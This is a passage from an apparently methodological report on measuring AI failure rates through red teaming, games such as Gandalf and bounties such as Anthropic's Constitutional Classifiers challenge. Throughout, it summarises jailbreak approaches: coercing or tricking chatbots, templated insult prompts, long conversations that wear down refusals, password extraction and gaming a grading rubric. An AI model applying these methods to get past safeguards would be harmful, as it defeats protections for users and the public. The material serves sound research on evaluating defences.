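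The annotators' scores for guardrail violations most closely measure what the red teamers were trying to cause. These scores were worse in red teaming than in field testing for every application: 3.87 against 3.42 for the travel planner, 5.40 against 3.26 for the television guide, and 4.24 against 2.50 for the meal planner. The instruction to attack therefore seems to have had the expected effect, although the effect is hard to see in the combined scores.

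The annotators' overall scores for the television guide were similar partly because the field conversations did worse on superfluous information, at 7.42 against 4.69. Each figure is almost the same across all three applications, and their category had only 65 annotations in the whole pilot, so they are probably weak evidence about any particular application.

Field testers' reports can't replace the annotators' labels either. The field testers' spoiler score for the television guide was a perfect 0.00, while the annotators' violation score for the field conversations was 3.26. Part of this gap may arise because annotators also counted withholding harmless information as a violation, which the spoiler question did not cover. Someone who has not seen an episode may also fail to recognise a spoiler. Even the annotators answered "unable to determine" 111 times in one set of 964 pilot annotations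 when asked whether a guardrail had failed.

*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters et al., 2024) argues that annotating all three kinds of conversation in the same way reveals the important differences between them. This helps, but the pilot still can't isolate the effect of the instructions. The red teamers had chosen to enter a contest to break AI systems. Under the evaluation plan, NIST also picked the television series they would attack, while field testers named their own. If one group did worse, the cause could be the instructions, the people or the series.

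A later study could recruit one pool of people and assign them at random to use the application or attack it. Both groups would discuss the same series and answer the same core questions, with extra questions for each role. The researchers would average both groups' answers in the same way. Any difference too large to be due to chance would then be an effect of the instructions.

### How the wording of an attack changes its success

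The review of red-teaming instructions by Feffer and colleagues covered 38 exercises with people and 190 methods that used software. They identified thirteen ways that instructions and their settings differ. Some concern the text, such as its length and how precisely it describes the harm. Others concern working conditions, such as time limits and incentives. Organisers gave testers between thirty minutes and two weeks, and motivated them with fixed pay, prizes or appeals to help make AI safer.

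Feffer and colleagues based their simulations on five sets of instructions written for human red teamers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The least detailed versions named only a broad kind of harm, such as physical harm. The middle level named a narrower one, such as loss of life, and the most detailed added a specific example. Another copy of the model then used each version to write 100 attacks against each of five models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results, and a separate model judged whether each one had succeeded.

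| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Description of the harm | broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, exact 17.3% |
| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | with 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | with 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Attacks succeeded about 1.5 times as often when testers' instructions included examples. A company could therefore report a large apparent improvement in safety just by removing the examples.

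The figures for how exactly the harm was described are averages, and the pattern differed by type of harm. For harms to autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% with the broadest description to 15.3% with the most exact, and for physical harms it fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. It recovered at the most exact level only for psychological harms, where it went from 20.7% to 16.0% and then to 22.7%. Naming a grave physical harm made one of the better-defended models refuse more often. A designer therefore can't assume that testers given exact instructions will always find more failures, or always find fewer.

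Feffer and colleagues also found that instructing testers to pursue a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for switching the target model. If two companies each test their own model for different harms, much of the difference between their results may come from the choice of harms.

The evidence is strongest for the effects of the kind of harm and the level of detail, because the experimenters set these. They classified the instructions by length, examples and definitions only afterwards. The examples and definitions also came from the five original texts, so another feature of the texts with examples might explain their higher success rate.

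People may also respond differently from the simulated attackers, partly because the language model that wrote the attacks had safety training. It refused the task until the experimenters turned off its reasoning. A definition of a serious harm might make such a model more cautious but help a person recognise a successful attack. People can also get bored by long instructions, unlike software. The main patterns held when Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more capable model as the attacker, so they are probably not a quirk of one model, but the repeat didn't test human attackers either.

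An older experiment, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), randomised the instructions given to human attackers. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed chatbot. For each conversation, a computer filled in a template by choosing at random which rule the person should try to break, what kind of use to imitate (such as looking up facts), and whether the approach should be low, medium or high in "adversariality". At the highest level, the instructions suggested that people "beg, threaten, persuade, trick" or coerce the chatbot. Participants chose the topic and decided when to stop, and they were paid for their time, which gave them no reason to rush.

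This design suits research on user intent well. Because the computer assigned the levels at random, more aggressive people could not choose the most aggressive role, and any reliable difference in failure rates would come from the instructions. But Weidinger and colleagues did not publish the failure rate at each level. They used the randomisation mainly to compare demographic groups, and found that the chatbot's tendency to produce hate speech or stereotypes depended on combinations of race and gender, which testing race and gender separately would have missed.

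### Attackers from the group under attack

People who have faced a stereotype know the forms it takes, so Weidinger and colleagues tested whether they are better at drawing it out of a chatbot. The study assigned half the attacks concerning each demographic group to its own members and half to outsiders. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of their conversations and outsiders in 29%, which was not a significant difference.

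Who judged the conversations mattered more. Annotators from the targeted group said the chatbot had broken a rule on hate speech or stereotypes in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for other annotators. (The paper's text gives 30% for other annotators, but the 39% in its table is closer to their rates for the separate rules.) The difference was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but too small to be reliable for stereotypes (44% against 41%). Members were more likely to object when the chatbot alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype.

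The attackers' behaviour also affected the verdicts. Some annotators blamed the attacker, not the chatbot, when the attacker had forced or tricked it into breaking a rule. If annotators in a mixed study think this way, they may excuse a reply in an adversarial conversation that they would condemn in an ordinary one, making the adversarial failure rate look too low. Weidinger and colleagues told annotators to judge only what the system did, which can reduce the problem, but some still assigned blame.

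In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at attackers who had personally experienced the harm. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that employers and others often treat as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. Each had 45 minutes to make a chatbot produce stereotypes about this group. Most attacked the chatbots they normally used.

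The participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful, a success rate of 63%, or 80% if the ambiguous ones count. This rate can't be compared with the 26% for members in STAR, because Kim and colleagues let people choose the chatbot, gave them optional attack templates and had them score their own results. The study also had no comparison group of people from prestigious universities, so it can't show that experience of the stereotype raised the success rate.

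One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive district would hire only graduates of famous universities. He wondered whether people really talked like that, so he asked the chatbot to play such a parent. A tester without his experience might never have thought of the scene. Most participants struggled at first but improved quickly after their first success, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time, so a longer session might well have produced a different success rate.

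On scales from 1 to 10, the participants rated their effort at 8.4, the mental demand at 7.0 and their frustration at 5.8. Their distress rose sharply during the session, and afterwards they felt that others valued their group less, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend further support. Participants also said that helping to protect others gave them a sense of agency.

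These effects limit what researchers can ask attackers to do. Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, monitored distress throughout and let people stop at any time. Those precautions are right, but the people most affected by a harm may be missing from a study of it as a result. Researchers also have to end a session that is hurting someone, even though a real attacker could choose to continue.

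### A simulated user who never gives up

Software can keep attacking for longer than researchers could reasonably ask a volunteer to. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a language model play a hostile user who pursued one forbidden request through a whole conversation. They tested three models that anyone can download, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, using one request for specialised medical advice and another about building weapons. Each model faced a copy of itself as the user, so neither side had a more capable model.

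Across the six combinations of model and request, between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe. By the sixth reply the range had fallen to 38–61%, and by the fifty-first to 15–44%. Salmani and Lewis generated two versions of every message in the early part of the conversation and followed every branch. For the long conversations, they followed 2,500 single paths for each combination.

If every reply had the same independent chance of being unsafe, the share of safe replies would stay level throughout a conversation. The steep fall shows that the chance of failure rose as the conversation went on. In the prompt-injection results in the previous section, by contrast, success rose more slowly over repeated attempts than it would have if the attempts were independent. One possible reason for the difference is that a new attempt often starts with no history, whereas a long conversation keeps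 every earlier concession in the model's context.

The model's replies kept getting worse even as the classifier that judged them rated a growing share of the user's messages as safe, so the user wasn't simply sending more extreme messages. Salmani and Lewis think the accumulated history may have made the model more compliant. But they warn that an innocent-looking follow-up question can still pursue the original harmful goal, and their experiment can't separate the effect of the history from that of the later questions.

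The simulated user also kept talking after getting an unsafe reply, which a person would have little reason to do. Many of the unsafe replies near the end may therefore come from conversations in which the model had first replied unsafely much earlier. The 15% figure is the share of replies that were safe at that point, and doesn't mean that 85% of attackers would first succeed there. The number of turns before the first unsafe reply would be more informative for a user study, and Salmani and Lewis recommend measuring it in future evaluations.

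Two requests and one automated judge are too few to show how common the decline is, but its size is a good reason to record the length of every conversation. If red teamers average sixteen turns and ordinary users three, some of the difference in their failure rates could come from length alone. A study could check this by comparing the groups at the same turn, or by asking some ordinary users to continue longer.

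### What an assigned attacker shares with a real one

An assigned attacker can send the same message as a real one, so any forbidden answer they get is one the system can give. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that red teaming often serves only as an "existence proof" that a failure is possible. It argues that to compare attack success rates, researchers also have to specify the threat model and what counts as success.

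Assigned and real attackers differ most in what they want. NIST's red teamers sought spoilers because NIST had told them to, and had no use for them afterwards. Someone who wants instructions for a crime needs them to work, so they may reject a vague or mistaken answer that a tester would record as a success, and may keep asking until they get a good enough one. An assigned attacker's success rate could therefore be higher or lower than a real attacker's, depending on how strictly the annotators judge and how long the session lasts.

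Assigned attackers also run different risks from real ones. Weidinger and colleagues assured their testers that nobody would attribute their messages to them. A customer who sent the same messages might lose an account or attract the attention of the police. Assigned attackers can therefore be blunt, whereas real ones have reason to disguise what they are doing. A safeguard built to detect blunt requests could do well in the study and badly after release.

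Results also depend on how testers are selected. Kennedy and colleagues describe how the organisers of the ARIA contest chose participants for a second, in-person exercise from its 30 highest scorers. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but a success rate from the best 30 of 457 people would be higher than a typical entrant's, though it might still understate what a professional criminal can do. Reporting the spread of results across testers, as well as the average, lets readers decide which part of the range is closest to the attackers they are worried about.

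STAR includes a rough test of whether red teamers find the failures that occur in real use. Weidinger and colleagues compared the subjects of conversations from three red-teaming projects, including STAR, with those of conversations in which real users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations, but only about 1% of the STAR conversations and even less of the other two collections. Images and software made up 13% of the flagged conversations and almost none of the red teaming. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of one red-teaming collection but only 0.4% of the flagged conversations.

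This comparison is mainly with dissatisfied customers, because an attacker who gets a forbidden answer has no reason to complain. STAR's testers also couldn't upload documents, which some real users could. The result is good evidence that red teaming misses many failures that bother ordinary users, but almost no evidence about how closely red teamers resemble real attackers.

Testers assigned to act as ordinary users are in an artificial situation too. NIST's field testers planned a meal because NIST told them to suppose they wanted one. NIST then asked how likely they were to cook it, which is reasonable but doesn't show whether they would. Someone actually shopping for a child with a nut allergy would probably check the ingredients more carefully and might notice an error that a field tester would miss. Field testing may therefore also misjudge how often a failure leads to harm.

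Successful attacks in a study are better evidence about real-world attacks than failed ones. If a volunteer gets a forbidden answer within 45 minutes, a more determined person probably can too, but even if every volunteer fails, someone with more time, more skill or a stronger motive may still succeed. A company that uses its assigned attackers' success rate in place of the adversarial failure rate should also calculate the total with a much higher figure to see whether its choice of model would change.

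## What games and bounties for volunteer attackers measure

Assigned attackers do what a researcher asks and usually stop when the session ends. Games and bounties attract people who already want to attack. A game offers them a puzzle, and a bounty pays them for the flaws they report. Either can collect far more attacks than most researchers could afford to commission, but the organisers don't control who takes part.

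Volunteer attackers are keener than typical users and more adaptive, because they study each refusal and change their approach. That makes them a good test of a defence but a poor guide to ordinary use. They don't represent criminals either, because they know the organisers want them to attack, they risk no punishment, and they lose little by giving up when they get bored. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes its researchers' approach as "rooted in curiosity". HackerOne runs bounties and is promoting its own service, but the description also fits the attackers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed. Outside a contest, many of these volunteers would be curious users rather than adversarial ones.

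### Gandalf, a game about stealing a password

In the online game Gandalf, a chatbot is given a secret password and players try to get it to reveal it. More than a million people have played since the security company Lakera launched the game in May 2023. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) turned it into an experiment in *Gandalf the Red*. They work for Lakera and so have a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need better defences, but they published their data for others to check.

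In October and early November 2024, 15,448 players submitted 279,675 prompts. The game randomly gave each player one of three OpenAI models, which are now old, and one of three tasks for the chatbot: general conversation, summarising text or discussing wizards. The first level had no defence, and the second added a one-sentence instruction to keep the password secret. The next three levels came in random order. One blocked messages and replies containing certain words, one had a second copy of the model check each exchange, and one gave the chatbot long, detailed instructions. The final level combined all three defences.

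A password makes success easy to measure because players either enter the right word or don't, and no annotator has to judge how harmful a reply was. The random order also gave the three middle defences similar players.

Only people who had beaten all three middle levels reached the final level, so its players differed from those at the middle levels. When GPT-4 acted as a general chatbot, players failed in 93% of sessions against the detailed instructions but in only 78% against the final level, which used the same instructions and two further defences. The failure rate probably fell because the weaker players had already dropped out, since the extra defences are unlikely to have made the password easier to steal. A study that lets successful attackers advance could avoid this problem by sending some randomly chosen newcomers straight to the last level.

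### Separate measures for attackers and users

Pfister and colleagues analyse the game with a threat model called D-SEC (Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model). It includes a developer who builds and defends an application, attackers who try to exploit it, and users who make legitimate requests. Attackers' and users' sessions come from separate probability distributions, so each group has its own pattern of requests, session lengths and outcomes. Both distributions can change with the defence, because people react to it.

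The unit is the session, a series of requests from one person, who can learn from each reply before sending the next. The model records two numbers for each session: *N*, the number of requests, and *B*, which is 1 if the defence blocked the session and 0 if it did not. For an attacker, *B* = 1 means that every attack failed and *B* = 0 means that one succeeded. For a user, *B* = 1 means that the defence blocked at least one legitimate request and *B* = 0 means that it blocked none. This gives two rates:

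- Attacker failure rate (AFR) = the probability that *B* = 1 in an attacker's session
- Session completion rate (SCR) = the probability that *B* = 0 in a user's session

If every attacker made only one attempt, the attacker failure rate would be one minus the attack success rate. The session completion rate is one minus the rate of over-refusal, counted per session. D-SEC combines security, *Q*, and usefulness to legitimate users, *R*, into a single score for the developer:

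*V* = (1 − λ)*Q* + λ*R*

Pfister and colleagues suggest using AFR for *Q* and SCR for *R*. The developer chooses λ, a number from 0 to 1. The best defence blocks everything at λ = 0, where only security counts, and nothing at λ = 1, where only usefulness counts.

Everyone who plays Gandalf is attacking it, so the game provides no data on legitimate users. To stand in for those users, Pfister and colleagues took 1,000 general prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and wrote 60 borderline prompts that were legitimate but likely to look suspicious, such as a request for good ways to protect a password. They tested each defence in the general chatbot on both sets and counted each prompt as a one-request session.

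### How λ changes which defence wins

The published figures for GPT-4o-mini as a general chatbot, with the borderline prompts standing in for users, show how the choice of λ can matter. The detailed instructions had an AFR of 0.88 and an SCR of 0.881. The checker, the second copy of the model that reviewed each exchange, stopped fewer attackers (AFR 0.56) but had a higher SCR (0.983).

| λ | *V*, detailed instructions | *V*, checker | Better |
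|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.67 | Detailed instructions |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.77 | Detailed instructions |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.94 | Checker |

At λ = 0.9, for example, the checker scores 0.1 × 0.56 + 0.9 × 0.983, or 0.94. The two defences tie at λ ≈ 0.76.

Pfister and colleagues found a similar reversal when they combined the three middle defences. At λ = 0.5, blocking a message if any defence objected scored 0.75, while blocking only if all three objected scored 0.57. At λ = 0.75, the first rule scored 0.68 and the second 0.78. An intermediate rule scored higher than both at these two values of λ.

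λ is not the benign share of use, although the two are related. If benign users hold 99% of sessions and a refused session is as bad as a stolen password, λ should be 0.99, and the checker wins easily. The detailed instructions prevent 0.32 more thefts per attacker's session than the checker, but they also cause about 0.10 more refused sessions per user's session. With 99 users' sessions for every attacker's, they are worth using only if a stolen password is at least 32 times as bad as a refused session. A developer who picks λ directly is making this judgement about severity without stating it.

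The choice of benign data matters just as much. On the 1,000 general prompts, the defense with detailed instructions refused 0.1% and the checker refused 0.3%, so the detailed instructions score better at every λ. The trade-off appears only on the borderline prompts. Of the 59 that remained after filtering, the defense with detailed instructions refused seven and the checker refused one. The 95% interval for the first of these refusal rates runs from 5% to 23%, and that uncertainty alone means the two defenses could tie anywhere from about λ = 0.6 to λ = 0.9. Although the game collected more than a quarter of a million attacks, the comparison depends on a few dozen invented questions. As Pfister and colleagues recommend, a developer with a real application should collect requests from its users.

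The attacker failure rate may overstate the protection against a thief who has a reason to continue. A session ends when the player wins or stops playing, so players who quit out of boredom are counted as failures. Those who beat GPT-4o-mini's detailed instructions needed 35 prompts on average, compared with 16 for the checker. Some of the 88% who failed might have succeeded if they had cared more about the password.

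### Harm to users that blocking rates miss

A defence can make answers worse without blocking anything. Pfister and colleagues compared replies to ordinary prompts from models with and without defensive instructions. Detailed instructions shortened GPT-4's median reply by about 15% and changed its content, even though the model refused only 0.2% of the general prompts. A one-sentence instruction shortened the median reply by about 2%.

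Length is a rough measure of quality, since some people prefer shorter answers. The result still shows that a session completion rate near 100% doesn't mean users are getting the same service. A user study could have benign participants do the same task with and without the defence and rate the answers without knowing which version they had. Attackers can't provide this information because they aren't doing an ordinary task that the defence could interfere with.

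Recording whole sessions also lets researchers test defences that respond to a person's behaviour over time. Pfister and colleagues took successful attacks that none of the middle defences had detected and replayed the players' earlier prompts. Ending a session after the combined defence had flagged three prompts would have stopped 75% of these attacks. But the players did not know about any such limit, and real attackers who did might send fewer suspicious messages or open new accounts.

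The estimate of how much the limit would inconvenience users is also uncertain. Pfister and colleagues built artificial user sessions by joining unrelated prompts until the sessions were as long as the attackers'. Most people with a quick question would stop much sooner, so the limit would bother them less. But a student with cryptography homework might ask several suspicious-looking questions in a row and be locked out.

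### A bounty for dangerous answers

Stealing a password in a game harms nobody, so it can't show how hard people would have to work to get dangerous information. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran to test this. The company had built classifiers, separate models that check prompts and replies, to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

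About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. A language model scored most applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and the highest scorers got in. Inviting people who seemed likely to misuse the system's answers would be irresponsible. But screening for ethics also removes the people the defence is meant to stop, and those who remain may differ from them in skills and habits.

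Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 participants were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on the great majority of questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that universal jailbreaks are the greatest danger because a novice following a complex process would need many reliable answers.

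To define success, the researchers had models without safeguards answer the questions. Software turned those answers into a rubric listing the key points for each question, and another model counted how many of those points a participant's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the answers from models without safeguards.

Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and submitted 113 reports. No report passed on all ten questions, although nine reports passed on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no participant passed on more than six questions, even across all their reports. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and four on the hardest, so a different set of questions could have noticeably changed the result.

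The rubric could err in either direction. Sharma and colleagues read some of the high-scoring answers and found many that contained the right terms but would not have helped anyone carry out the task, because the participants had learned to beat the grader. Participants had little reason to improve an answer that had already passed, so the bounty may have missed more complete attacks. Paying for a score encourages people to pursue the score, so a study should have experts read a sample of both passes and failures.

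Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog to making a universal jailbreak the goal, because an attack that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. His objection is sound for harms that an attacker could cause with only one answer. If a study publishes the number of questions answered in each report, as Sharma and colleagues did, readers can apply a different standard.

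The most important qualification is that the bounty tested a system too restrictive to release, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, including requests from benign users.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that refused about 1.7% of traffic and blocked a larger share of sampled bounty prompts. But people had written those prompts to attack the prototype, not the new version.

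### A break on the sixth day

In February 2025 Anthropic held a week-long public contest to get its system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. For the first five days nobody got answers to all eight questions. Four entrants succeeded in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the contest had closed after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody had broken the system.

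The time the attackers took is hard to translate into real conditions. The contest graded participants immediately, whereas a criminal would have to follow a chemical procedure to find out whether it worked. Anthropic also left the defence unchanged throughout, although in normal use it could have investigated people who repeatedly set off the classifiers. Both differences made the attackers' work easier. Prize money may also have affected the time, since Anthropic announced it only on the third day.

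Four out of 339 is also not the success rate for everyone who tried. A graph on the page shows 339 people passing the first question, which suggests Anthropic's count of participants left out anyone who failed it.

### The successor's results

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four designs, the last meant for everyday use. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of eight questions.

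| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In a month of real traffic, the final system refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming, participants found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This result is much more useful than the first bounty's because it comes from a system that ordinary people could tolerate.

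The size of the improvement is less certain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals from the first generation's published rate of 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. Some of the refusals may also have been correct, since real traffic includes attackers.

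The evidence on security is limited because high-risk vulnerabilities were rare. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the older design, participants would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and by chance they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. That calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats queries as independent, when one skilled person may send thousands. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic also changed half the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their rubrics. The differences in the table therefore reflect changes in the bounty as well as in the defences.

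Another finding suggests that the bounty did not reach the most capable attackers. No participant found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model behind the two-stage classifier to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using considerable effort and automated tools.

### Counting only the attackers who were caught

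The number of vulnerabilities per query depends on which queries count as attacks. Some people may have joined the bounty to use the model for other purposes, and their queries would make the defence look stronger than it was. Cunningham and colleagues therefore counted only queries from participants whose refusal rate was above 5%. This rule probably excludes most of those people, since someone using the model for office work would rarely trigger a weapons classifier.

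But the rule could also exclude a successful attacker. Suppose a participant sends 1,000 queries while looking for a weakness, and the classifier blocks 100 of them. The participant then finds a method that works and sends 1,500 more queries, none of which the classifier blocks. The participant's refusal rate is now 4%, so all 2,500 queries drop out of the count. The rule counts participants as attackers only if the defence blocked enough of their queries, but the bounty is supposed to test whether the defence blocks attackers.

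Excluding these transcripts doesn't necessarily make the system look safer. If the participant reports the method, the vulnerability still counts but the queries don't, so the published rate is slightly too high. If the participant keeps the method private, the rate omits the vulnerability with or without the rule. Losing the transcripts matters more, because they may contain the most worrying attacks.

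The rule could also distort comparisons between systems. A weak classifier flags fewer attacks, so more attackers fall below the 5% threshold. Its vulnerabilities are then divided by fewer queries, which makes it look even worse compared with a strong classifier. Some of the apparent improvement from one design to the next could come from this effect, but the published figures don't show how much. The first bounty's definition of an active participant has the same flaw, because it excluded anyone the classifiers blocked fewer than three times, no matter how many of their attacks succeeded.

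Publishing the rate with and without the rule would show how much the rule affects it. Researchers could also ask participants to label their sessions as attacks or other use, and read a random sample of sessions from participants with low refusal rates. Giving people less reason to misuse the bounty is better still. Cunningham and colleagues partly did this by replacing general credits with access to a designated version of the model.

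### A rate and a proof of existence

To calculate a success rate, researchers need a record of failed attacks as well as successful ones. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four chatbots the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested gave information that could help someone plan an attack. This shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they do.

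A lack of successes proves much less than a success does. None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty found a universal jailbreak. Even if they were a random sample of some larger group of attackers, that result would be compatible with up to about 1.6% of the group succeeding.

Companies sometimes respond to proof that an attack exists by reporting how often they now block it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". That is good evidence that Anthropic fixed most of a known problem. But an attacker who can retry may still get through, and the figure doesn't cover techniques nobody has reported yet.

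## Paid participants who cheat, joke or hand the task to a chatbot

Crowdworkers paid to break a chatbot may want only the fee, unlike contest entrants, who want to win. They usually get paid however little thought they put into the work. Researchers use them anyway because an online platform can supply hundreds in an afternoon.

Some crowdworkers do the minimum needed to get paid. Others give joke answers, lie about who they are in order to qualify, or have a language model do the task. Some of these behaviours raise the measured failure rate and others lower it. The table shows the likely effects if the imaginary meal-planning company pays people with food allergies to plan a dinner and then answer a questionnaire.

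| Behaviour | Failures in the transcripts | Harms that participants report |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the minimum | Down, because a short, easy conversation gives the chatbot few chances to fail | Up for rare harms if people click at random, down if they always click "no problem" |
| Giving joke answers | Up, because absurd requests get strange replies | Up, most of all for rare and dramatic harms |
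| Faking eligibility | Often down, because someone without an allergy has little reason to ask about it | Often down, because they may not notice the allergen |
| Using a language model | Probably down, because its requests are clear and conventional | Probably down, because its answers tend to be positive |

In red teaming, a lazy attacker usually fails more often, but one who finds a trick that works can keep using it until the payments stop.

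### Paying by the attack

Anthropic ran into this problem in an early red-teaming project, which tested models that are now out of date. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks from 324 US crowdworkers. They recruited 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, and 17 through the freelance site Upwork. The workers had to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". After each message they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, about 35% of the attacks succeeded.

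On MTurk, each set of five conversations paid between $7.50 and $9.50, and workers could do as many sets as they liked. Some wrote a template asking for an insult, with blanks for the target and the first letter, and filled it in repeatedly. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the pay, since workers who finish more tasks in an hour earn more. Each completed template went into the dataset as a separate attack, so the success rate for those workers measures how often one idea works when repeated and gives almost no information about how many different ideas would work.

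About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, roughly 620 each, while the others averaged about 28. Ganguli and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 used templates, so some may simply have been keen. Either way, the earlier design-effect formula, with the same correlation of 0.1, implies that 620 conversations from one person provide about as much information as ten from different people.

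A prolific tester can also dominate the average. Suppose nine testers each make 20 varied attacks and succeed with 8, while a tenth sends 620 copies of a template that works 5% of the time. The pooled success rate is 13%. Averaging the ten testers' individual rates gives 36.5%, which is closer to the typical tester's 40%. A study should publish both figures.

Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random, which should have spread the templates across the models. They also repeated their analysis, adjusting for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill, and their main conclusions held. The comparisons between models are therefore more trustworthy than the 35%. That figure also depends on workers' opinions of their own attacks. When three other people reviewed each of 1,000 conversations, their agreement on which attacks had succeeded was only poor to fair.

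### How a few bad answers swamp a rare harm

Suppose a company surveys its users about whether its chatbot has ever given them advice that hurt them. The true rate is 0.5%, but 4% of respondents choose "yes" or "no" at random. The careful respondents contribute 0.96 × 0.5%, or 0.48%, and the random ones contribute half of 4%, or 2%. The measured rate is therefore about 2.5%, five times the true one, and about four in five of the reported harms never happened.

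The same 4% would hardly change the estimate for a common problem. If 40% of users had received a reply that ignored part of their question, the reported rate would be 40.4%. A larger survey wouldn't correct the estimate for the rare harm, because it would include the same share of random answers. An improvement would also be hard to see. If a new version of the chatbot halved the true rate of the harm to 0.25%, the reported rate would only fall from 2.48% to 2.24%.

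Subtracting the random answers is as sensitive to small errors as the earlier correction for false alarms. If 5% of answers are random and the researcher assumes 4%, the corrected rate comes out at about 1%, twice the true rate.

Bad answers seem to have misled the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2020, when 4% of respondents to its online survey said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent COVID-19. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the survey with two samples, 1,288 people in all, and got 4% both times. They also added questions with only one sensible answer. In the first sample, 6% of people said they had suffered a fatal heart attack and 12% claimed to know a word that doesn't exist. Among people who failed any of these checks, 38% reported drinking or gargling bleach, another household cleaner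 or soapy water, compared with 1.3% of everyone else.

Checks alone did not remove every doubtful report. In the second sample, 12 of the 473 people who had passed them (2.5%) still reported swallowing or gargling a cleaning product. Litman and colleagues asked these 12 whether they had meant to say yes. Only three confirmed it, and two of them had done it by accident. The third claimed to weigh 1,900 pounds and typed random letters when asked to describe how they had done it.

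Researchers running a chatbot study can go further because they usually have the transcripts. They can ask anyone who reports harmful advice to point to the reply that contained it, and then read that reply. They should also read a random sample of conversations from people who reported nothing, because checking only the reports can lower the measured rate of harmful advice but can't reveal harm that participants missed.

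### Jokers who claim to belong to a small group

Some false answers are deliberate. Medical Xpress (2014) describes research by Joseph Robinson-Cimpian on "mischievous responders", teenagers who make a game of giving false answers to anonymous surveys. They tend to give several false answers, so a teenager who invents a disability may also invent a drug habit. Litman and colleagues describe a national US study in which 253 people said they had used an artificial limb for more than a year. Interviewers who met them in person could confirm only two of these claims.

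Jokers do the most damage to comparisons between a small group and everyone else. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, Robinson-Cimpian warned that a few members of a majority who pretend to belong to a minority can badly distort estimates of the gap between the two groups. Suppose a survey of 1,000 meal-planner users includes 20 with a nut allergy, one of whom received a dangerous recipe, a rate of 5%. If ten jokers, 1% of the sample, claim both an allergy and a dangerous recipe, the rate among supposed allergy sufferers rises to 11 out of 30, or 37%.

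According to a summary by the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, Robinson-Cimpian's later work found that doubtful answers inflated some differences between gay and straight teenagers but not others. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that pranks explain every alarming gap. Rare outcomes such as heroin use were the most vulnerable, and the estimates changed with the screening method, so a study of a rare harm should give its result under more than one screening rule.

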